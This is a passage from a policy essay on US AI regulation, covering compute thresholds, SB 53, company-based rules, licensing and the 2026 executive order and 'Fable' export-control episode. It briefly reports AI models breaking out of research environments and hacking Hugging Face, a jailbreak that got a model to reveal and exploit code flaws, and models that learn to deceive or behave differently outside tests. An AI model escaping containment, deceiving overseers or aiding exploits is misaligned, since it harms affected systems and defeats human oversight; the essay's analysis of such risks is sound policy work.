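Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made a detailed technical case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so lawmakers who rely on a threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She noted, for example, that much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, soon outperformed Falcon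 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon 180B.

Falcon may just have been an inefficient model, but the trend is general. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the method combines the trend in models' capabilities with data on their training compute to separate gains due to larger training runs from those due to better software.

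At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train needs about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. It falls below even the European threshold in about 15 months. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so the law will be 15 months old around the start of 2027.

The real decline is probably more uneven than this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses the many improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. A developer with a small budget may therefore get much less than a sixfold gain. This matters little for the step from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25, since both are large runs, but it makes projections several years ahead unreliable. Companies also keep many of their improvements secret, so the threshold is likely to fail first for the leading developers and later for everyone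 else.

Compute thresholds also miss what a model gains by reasoning at run time, because they count only the operations used in training. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Such models do better when they have more time. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 uncounted operations to produce 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

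OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put it at about 100 billion parameters, but they warn that the figure could be wrong. A model that size would need around 167 trillion training tokens to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, more than ten times as many as Meta used, so o1-mini almost certainly fell below it.

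Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, raises a similar problem. The small model picks up much of the larger one's ability, but only its own training counts toward the threshold. Lawmakers can address this. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered distilled versions of frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

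How to count training compute is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the compute a company uses to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. They also ask what happens if models keep learning after release, since all use would then be training. They expect companies to choose whichever answers keep them below the threshold, and regulators to spend their time auditing those choices.

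The law already answers some of these questions. Under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, compute used to generate artificial data and fine-tune a model counts toward the threshold. SB 53 also counts compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for the developer's later modifications. In a harder case, a covered model discovers a design that lets its successor be trained with far less compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the successor too, and they expect lawmakers to find such questions difficult to settle clearly. That should worry safety advocates, because automated AI research is one of the dangers they most want the law to address.

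### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

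Kaplan also gave evidence that later training can add a lot of ability. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test settings, so small gaps may mean nothing. Still, a regulator who looked only at pretraining would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

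SB 53 still covers Anthropic if the company has ever started a training run above the law's computing-power threshold, even one it didn't finish. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces the law's definition of a frontier developer, a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition sets no time limit.

Kaplan's use of "most" implies that at least one Claude model of 2026 exceeded 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded that threshold. So Anthropic is almost certainly still a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

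SB 53 mostly doesn't cover Anthropic's smaller models. The safety framework and release reports it requires concern only frontier models, so Anthropic doesn't have to produce either for a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, however capable it is. If something goes wrong with that model, the law encourages Anthropic to report it but does not require it to. Anthropic publishes safety reports on such models anyway, but SB 53 was meant to keep the public from having to rely on a company's goodwill.

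The rule that counts later modifications covers some models that would otherwise fall below the threshold, because a company that keeps training an old model has to add up all the operations. But it wouldn't cover a new company that matched Anthropic's mid-sized models without ever starting a training run above 10^26 operations. Even with a billion dollars of revenue, that company would have no obligations under California's SB 53 and few under the New York and Illinois laws, which use the same threshold.

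These figures also weaken a complaint from David Sacks, who thinks safety advocates want to set the threshold too low. In October 2026 he asked on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute.) He was attacking a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the argument on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the threshold would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷.

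Kaplan published his figures four days later. If most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Other companies may well use more compute, and Kaplan is not neutral, since his employer, Anthropic, wants the lower threshold. But Sacks's 100-fold gap doesn't hold for Anthropic, one of the companies he most wants to distinguish from start-ups.

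Sacks is right that many more companies can afford a run of 10^25 operations than one of 10^26. The framework Amodei published in June deals with this by adding a test of company size, so that it covers only developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. If the draft bill keeps that test, it would exempt the independent developers and small firms that Sacks says he is defending.

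### The case for a crude filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI governance, gave the standard defence of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and want regulators to use it as a first filter, not as the only basis for deciding what precautions a developer must take. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to notify the government. The model would then undergo tests and a risk assessment, and the results would help decide what else the developer has to do.

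They argue that compute is better than the other available measures for that limited purpose. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and outsiders can check the amount in part, because large runs need many chips and often a cloud provider. A compute threshold is hard to evade, since training with less compute usually produces a weaker model. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves out small firms and university researchers without an explicit exemption.

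The alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. A count of users is available only after release, and it is a poor measure of a model that a company uses only internally. Testing for dangerous abilities would be more direct, but it would require testing every model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who dislike compute thresholds, also object to making dangerous abilities the trigger, because a company whose duties began when it found such an ability would have a reason not to look for one.

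This defence is convincing for a filter in general, but it depends on where the line is. If the filter takes in a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, nobody is obliged to examine that model further. Defenders therefore need a line low enough to take in nearly every model that might be dangerous, with light duties for those that turn out to be harmless. By that standard, 10^26 is now too high. The European line is closer to what Heim and Koessler describe. EU law also allows errors to be corrected in both directions, since the European Commission can designate a model below the line and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose the risk.

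### Who moves the line?

Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. California's legislature made that harder. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments removed this power and also excluded models below the compute threshold. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommendations on the definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Lawmakers would then have to pass a bill to adopt them.

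People who distrust regulators have a reason to like this arrangement, because elected legislators decide whom the law reaches. But legislating is slow, and at a sixfold gain a year, the threshold in a bill that takes 12 months to pass will be out of date by a factor of six. Even some free-market analysts want the definition kept current. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether the state keeps updating what "frontier" means.

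Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, it should rise as companies train larger ones. But a threshold meant to catch any model that could help someone make a pathogen should fall as models need less computing power to do so. Sacks's question about the frontier assumes the first purpose, while Amodei's list of four risks fits the second better. California has told its officials to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", in the words of Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Officials who followed that instruction could raise the threshold while models below it gain dangerous abilities.

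Hooker suggested a threshold that moves with the compute of other recent models, alongside a broader index of risk. The moving threshold would keep up with the frontier, but only the index could catch smaller models with dangerous capabilities that once required more compute.

### Regulating the company

Ball and the legal scholar Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these disputes by regulating companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, which could range from publishing safety information to something close to nuclear regulation.

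They compare AI developers with banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if something fails inside the bank, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI companies constantly change their products too, and some of their risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A capable agent without biological knowledge might become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that has it.

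A spending test is also easier to administer. Companies already keep accounts, legislators understand budgets better than training methods, and nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A $1 billion threshold would almost certainly cover Anthropic, whatever the size of its training runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although that includes the cost of serving customers.

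Dollar thresholds go out of date too. According to the same data, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, when it was already a leading developer. Unless its other research costs were larger than that, a $1 billion test would have missed it. As spending across the industry grows, the test will eventually cover companies far from the frontier, and Sacks's warning is fair on that point. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to adjust their figure, though less often than a compute threshold.

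Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two other weaknesses. The first is that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below the limit. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be easy to spot. The second is that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation, so they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

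Lawmakers and companies have started to mix the two approaches. The table shows how three rules would apply to four invented developers. "Large" means more than $500 million in AI revenue and more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Both start-ups have little revenue.

| Developer and its new model | SB 53 | Amodei's June 2026 framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording |
|---|---|---|---|
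| Large company with an earlier model above 10^26; new model at 5 × 10^25 | Covers the company, but few duties for the new model | Covered | Covered |
| Large company that has never exceeded 10^26; new model at 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up spending $600 million a year; new model at 2 × 10^26 | Covered, with lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up spending $100 million a year; new model at 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

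Amodei's framework and the spending test both do better than SB 53 at catching efficient models from rich companies, while SB 53 does better at catching a start-up that puts most of its money into one enormous training run. None of the three covers the last start-up, although by Ho and colleagues' estimate its model could do roughly what required 10^26 operations of training a year earlier. This gap results from protecting small firms, and how much it matters depends on whether last year's frontier models were dangerous.

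### Regulating the use

Neil Chilson and others on the tech right would apply the law to harmful uses of AI rather than to models or developers. Ball made a similar objection to SB 1047 in 2024. By 2025, however, he and Ramakrishnan thought use-based rules should not be the first resort for frontier AI, partly because of what happened when states tried to write them.

Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 and that resembled proposals in at least a dozen other states. It would have required AI developers and businesses that used AI to prepare risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan, insurance or similar things. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, since the platform's algorithm helps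 decide who sees the advertisement. Unlike SB 1047, which would have affected a handful of developers, HB 1709 could have reached ordinary employers across Texas.

Chilson could fairly reply that he wants nothing like Texas's HB 1709, which requires paperwork from everyone. The bill is evidence against preventive rules for every use, but not against ordinary enforcement after harm occurs.

But some dangers that worry safety advocates arise before there is any outside user to punish. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learns during training to deceive people. Its users would have little chance of noticing and might be its victims. A company could also run a dangerous model internally without selling it.

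Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, makes the use-based view more precise. He argues that the risk usually lies in particular abilities and in who can access them, so policy should focus there. He suggests that providers could watch for unusual patterns of use. He also thinks bank-style identity checks on customers who want the most sensitive functions are worth considering, though they have problems of their own. He wants defensive AI to spread widely and worries that supervising whole systems would slow that spread.

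This is a sensible way to deal with a hacker or would-be poisoner who uses a model through a company's servers, and it would bother most customers very little. It does much less about open-weight models, which anyone can run without a provider watching, or about a model that causes harm without anyone misusing it. It also can't replace testing, because a provider has to know that its model can help design a pathogen before it can decide which customers may use that ability. A law that requires this testing still has to specify which companies or models it covers.

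## What happens when AI models need approval before release?

Lawmakers can require the developers a law covers to do as little as notify the state, or they can forbid them to release any model without permission. The tech right has fought hardest against requiring permission. For three years the argument was about hypothetical laws, until the Trump administration held back the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

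### Notice, veto and approval

People on both sides use "licensing" loosely, for rules that work very differently. Under a notification rule, a developer tells the state what it has built and how it manages the risks, then releases the model when it likes. SB 53 works roughly this way. Under mandatory testing with a veto, the developer must let someone examine the model, and officials can stop or reverse the release if the results are bad enough. Under an approval rule, the developer can't release the model until officials approve it.

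A veto and an approval rule differ most when officials do nothing. Under a veto, the model comes out on schedule unless somebody in government gives a reason to stop it, while under an approval rule it waits. Officials who are short of staff or dislike the company can then delay the model without ever refusing it, so complaints about queues and political pressure are much stronger objections to an approval rule than to a veto.

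Altman's proposal in his May 2023 testimony was near the strict end. He recommended an agency that could grant and revoke licences, along with safety standards and independent audits. He didn't specify whether each new model would need its own licence. A licence can instead cover a company, as a bank's charter does, and let it launch products without seeking approval each time.

Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies, published a more careful version in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted government and industry to develop safety standards, and developers to register with a regulator and report to it. They considered several ways to enforce the standards, including giving a supervisor the power to punish violations and requiring a licence to develop or deploy frontier models. Licensing was only one of these options, though critics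 often treat the paper as simply demanding it.

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework of September 2023 would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body, on condition that they managed risks, tested models before deployment and reported incidents. The senators' 2025 bill did not require a licence. It would have required developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy evaluation programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying without taking part. The bill gave officials no express power to refuse a release because a model did badly in the evaluation.

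Anthropic's June 2026 framework is in the middle of the range. According to the summary the company published with Amodei's essay, developers would publish test results and regular risk reports, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of them. The government could "block or deter" a dangerous deployment, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that rise for repeat violations.

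Amodei's proposals include a power to stop models but don't require approval for each one. That makes the plan less strict than the comparison with aviation suggests, since the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The proposals do make testing mandatory, though, and if a law barred release until the tests were finished, slow testing would delay a model just as slow licensing would. Anyone who drafts a bill from the framework will have to resolve this, for example by setting a deadline after which the developer may release the model.

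| Proposal | What a developer must do | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Get a licence to work above a set level of capability | The work can't lawfully start |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Get a licence, with testing and incident reports as conditions | A company without a licence can't operate |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Take part in a federal evaluation | A developer that has cooperated can release |
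| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Test, publish the results and hire an evaluator | The developer can release once it has done so |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Nothing; it may offer the government early access | On paper, the developer can release |

### Testing against what standard?

A licensing office needs a standard to apply, and critics doubt that anyone has one. An aviation regulator can check whether a wing survives a known load. An AI tester can measure whether a model finds software flaws or helps with a pathogen, but this only shows how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. No developer has built safeguards that nobody can get around, so a standard has to specify how serious a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) must be to keep a model off the market. Anthropic's summary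 sets the threshold at "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", which leaves most of that judgement to whoever applies it.

An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, was more hopeful. It argued that Trump's order of June 2026, although it disclaims any licensing, begins to build a government benchmark that a mandatory system would need, one that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold in hacking. The benchmark could help officials identify which models to worry about, but not determine when a developer has done enough. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) compares the resulting designation to a risk label and warns against mistaking it for a seal of approval.

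Amodei once accepted this objection. He cites uncertainty about how to test for the risks as a reason he did not want binding rules in 2023 and 2024. He now thinks the risks are clear enough. He is probably right about hacking, since testers can have a model search real software for flaws and count how many it finds. I am less sure he is right about the danger of developers losing control of a model, because a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere.

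### What a month costs

Delay is expensive for AI companies because their products age quickly. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Dean Ball argued that developers recoup much of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. He added that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred companies that the government had picked.

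How much a hold costs depends on who doesn't have to wait. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. If the American government holds every closed model for 30 days and the Chinese developer carries on as before, the lead falls from about 91 days to 61:

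30 ÷ 91 ≈ 0.33

The hold shortens the lead by a third. In hacking, where Epoch AI estimated the lead at six to seven months in October, the hold would shorten it by about 15 percent.

This loss doesn't grow with each release, because if every model comes out 30 days late, the public frontier stays 30 days behind where it would have been and the lead stays at two months. A company also doesn't lose ground to rivals under the same rule, since its model and the one that replaces it both reach the market a month late. Ball's point about the narrow sales window therefore applies mainly to competition from companies the rule doesn't cover. Those companies may slow down a little too, because some of them train on the outputs of released American models. A government review could easily last longer than 30 days, though.

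The short lead also means that a veto wouldn't keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long. If the American government had permanently blocked a dangerous model in December 2026, anyone might have been able to download something comparable by March, or by summer if the danger was hacking. The delay would still give defenders time to repair their software.

### Models that nobody can recall

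Approval poses a different problem for open-weight developers. They lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Officials can't effectively reverse a release after that, so a veto works only if they use it before publication. In practice, they would have to examine every open-weight model first, which is close to requiring approval.

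An open-weight developer could meet at least some of the requirements, since it could give testers access to its model before release. A model that is safe only with its safeguards in place is a harder case, because anyone could remove them once the weights are published. Amodei has said he wants rules that allow open weights while addressing their specific risks, but he would have to explain how those rules would treat such a model. If they would forbid anyone from publishing it, the critics are right about the most capable open models, and safety advocates would have to defend that result openly.

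Approval before release also misses some dangers that arise during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Anthropic later confirmed three such break-ins by its own models. An agency that checks models only just before release has no say over what happens inside the laboratory. A rule for the whole company, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, could cover what happens there.

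### "A DMV for AI"

The best-known attack on approval came from David Sacks in August 2026, in reply to a post on X in which Amodei defended his views on regulation. Sacks said a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China, which wouldn't impose the same constraints on itself.

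Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of regulated industries thrive. San Francisco, for example, inspects its restaurants and has more than 3,000 of them. He adds that most people are glad the state licenses drivers and inspects cars. Kahn concedes that big restaurant chains find the rules easier to follow, but he thinks the public is still better off with the rules.

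But neither of the industries he cites needs permission for each new product. A restaurant with a permit can change its menu at any time. American car makers certify their own new models as meeting federal standards, and the government can order a recall afterwards. Cars are good evidence that an industry can operate under standards and a veto, but poor evidence about the effects of requiring approval before each release. Sacks's comparison has the same flaw, because the DMV doesn't approve new car models.

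Aviation and medicine are closer parallels, and Amodei uses both. Regulators in both industries check new products before the public can use them, and both industries are large, inventive and profitable. But an aircraft maker can sell one design for decades, which gives it time to recover the cost of years of certification. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large airliners, partly because of regulation, so the aviation example is unlikely to reassure people who worry about competition.

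Amodei himself provides evidence for the critics' point about medicine. Later in the same essay, he writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and that without reform, the number of drugs discovered with AI will overwhelm it. He thinks slow regulation is the bigger danger for the things AI helps to invent, but that weak regulation is the bigger danger for AI itself. These views are consistent if AI models are a greater threat to public safety than those inventions are. But anyone who thinks a drug regulator can become too cautious should expect that an AI regulator can too, and Amodei doesn't explain how his would avoid this.

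Sacks also thinks that only a company like Anthropic could easily comply with strict rules. Amodei answers that he tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, which is why his framework exempts developers below its revenue and spending limits. The exemption deals with the cost of tests and lawyers. It helps less with delays, which would hit a company hard as soon as it grew past the limits. Google can rely on income from its other products while a model awaits approval, but a young company with one model and a year's cash may not survive a long review.

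The objection about political power doesn't depend on costs. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued before the June order that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones might restrict a model's output. Amodei acknowledges this danger, and his proposed limits on the power to block releases are meant to reduce it.

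### June 2026

President Trump's administration took office opposed to such rules. Its position began to shift in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. By May the White House had drafted an order on testing frontier models, and Trump had invited technology executives to watch him sign it. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from Sacks and other tech leaders. Critics of the draft feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

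Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. As Tillipman describes it, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, its developer may give the government up to 30 days of access, down from 90 in the draft. Under section 3, the order cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Altman said the order got the balance right, and Anthropic also welcomed it.

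Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run before a developer releases the model to "trusted partners". Most people thought they ran before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have the model to themselves, so a company that took part could face a month of government access followed by a restricted stage of any length.

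Two free-market critics saw the risk immediately. Ball argued that the order would create licensing in practice. Kristian Stout, who approved of much of the order, warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the voluntary process could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents, slows innovation and gives future administrations leverage over developers. His warning came true within two weeks, under the administration that issued the order.

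Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 before anything the order called for had been set up. Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable as the public version of a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, with heavy safeguards. Within days, officials learned of a jailbreak. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, says the jailbreak got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Amazon also had concerns and took them to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

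The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but Anthropic didn't. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both Fable and Mythos, which barred anyone who wasn't a "U.S. person" from using them. Anthropic had no way to check its users' status, so it took the models down for everybody. The White House had used a law written for other purposes to remove two models from the market, just after disclaiming any power to license models.

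Many people thought Anthropic was a special case. It was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and it supported Democratic candidates. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer as saying that the administration's priority seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". Ball couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to one company or an extreme view of national security.

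OpenAI's next release made the first explanation less likely. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman told users that he had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that the controls were about the whole industry rather than Anthropic. OpenAI cooperated but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

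The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, according to Steptoe, Anthropic promised to report malicious use, look for weaknesses in its own security and coordinate later launches with officials. The department's AI laboratory tested Anthropic's new safety filter. On 8 July, according to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

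Fable and Mythos had been off the market for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 had been in limited release for 12. Those delays are about a fifth and an eighth of a three-month lead. They are shorter than the hold critics feared, and neither company lost its place at the frontier. Customers who had built products on Fable had more reason to worry, since the model disappeared overnight and nobody could tell them when it would come back.

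### A rulebook that few people could read

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House on 4 August. Companies that weren't invited didn't learn what was in it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview.

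Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's terms, including secure storage for the models, detailed logs of who uses them, and a review by officials from several parts of the administration. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that developers can submit closed models voluntarily and that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Chinese open-weight developers therefore have nothing to fear from it, while their American competitors have to stay on good terms with the White House. Sacks had predicted that a regulator of the kind Amodei wants would handicap the United States against China, but the administration he advises produced a version of that handicap without such a regulator.

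There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions and attack methods secret, because developers who saw the questions could train their models to pass, and hackers could learn from the attack methods. These risks do not justify hiding the pass mark or the procedure. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classified the benchmark and the threshold but did not require secrecy for the framework itself. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who does not oppose oversight, called the decision "baffling".

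On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework's contents, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Democrats in Congress were still asking for the framework in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. He still couldn't establish which models it covered, who had seen the framework, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, PBS News (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been told to report informally to a White House office.

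"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6. It is less clear whether the term still describes the system, because outsiders can't tell which companies waited for permission before later releases and which only gave notice.

Tillipman expects the pressure to last even if officials never threaten anyone again. The leading developers all sell to the federal government, and an agency can give a bidder a better score for having gone through the review. Once most bidders have done so, the agency can require it. She cites FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services that began as guidance to agencies and became a practical requirement for selling to the government. Congress then wrote it into law. A company that refuses the AI review might lose its federal customers, and private customers that work for the government, without breaking any law. The June order gives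 the company no right to challenge the designation in court.

### Ball's remedy

In *Leviathan Waking*, his account of the Fable affair published in Hyperdimensional on 16 June, Ball asks readers to imagine a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company releases a powerful medicine without using a new, voluntary safety check, a few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Officials can't say whether they want a fix for one side effect, a fix for all of them, or just an apology. Within weeks, the country has gone from having almost no control over drugs to controlling them in ways nobody can predict.

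Ball blames both Anthropic and the government. Anthropic had good reason to think it could release Fable, because the order was voluntary, its programme didn't exist yet, and Sacks had recently praised OpenAI for making a comparable model widely available. But he thinks the company was naive to rely on the text of an order while it was fighting the administration in court. He is harder on the government in his follow-up essay of 26 June, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) republished in part. He writes that nobody, including the officials who grant permission, knows what a company must do to get it.

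Ball (2026) had already announced in *That Untravell'd World* on 18 June that OpenAI had hired him, so he was writing about a hold on his future employer's product. His criticism of how officials treated Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, is harder to explain by self-interest. Critics on the left who otherwise have little in common with him reached the same conclusion. In August, Conner wrote in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president could secretly let one political party have a new model before an election and deny it to the other. He had no evidence that anyone had done this, but the published rules would not prevent it.

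Ball's remedy is a deal between Anthropic and the government, followed by a law from Congress that restrains both industry and officials. He admires the FDA's procedure for drugs, though he says he doesn't want an "FDA for AI". A statute lists the grounds for refusing a drug, the agency has to explain a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal, ultimately to a court.

Ball also thinks, following the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, that elected politicians should settle questions of value, such as how much catastrophic risk to accept. Private bodies under public supervision would settle technical questions, such as how serious a particular jailbreak is, and would compete to do it well. Amodei's framework also leaves room for private testers, so the two men are much closer on this than the fight over "licensing" suggests. But in these essays Ball doesn't endorse the power to block releases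 that Amodei proposes.

The Fable affair is strong evidence for the objection about political leverage, at least where officials have discretion and no published criteria. A company on bad terms with the government lost its product for 19 days. Another cooperated and still waited, and neither could point to a rule that it had broken or met. The affair is much weaker evidence against a statute like the one Amodei wants. Officials in June had no list of grounds, no duty to give reasons and no appeals process, so the episode can't show how they would have behaved under those constraints. A statute might well have made them slower, and it wouldn't by itself have defined how bad a jailbreak has to be to justify action.

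Safety advocates also can't be sure that a good statute would have prevented the affair, because Commerce acted under export-control powers that exist whether or not Congress passes an AI law. Even if Congress created a new power to block models, with every protection Amodei lists, an administration that found it inconvenient could still use the older powers. Conner recognizes this and asks Congress to require disclosure and court review for any restriction on an AI model, whichever law officials use to impose it.

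## Does AI need a new regulator?

A law that requires officials to test AI models or block some of them must assign that work to a government body. Critics on the tech right say a new AI agency would lack expert staff, expand beyond its intended role, and entrench early guesses about risk. Several of them would instead rely on private auditors licensed by the state or on ordinary negligence law.

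### What advocates have proposed

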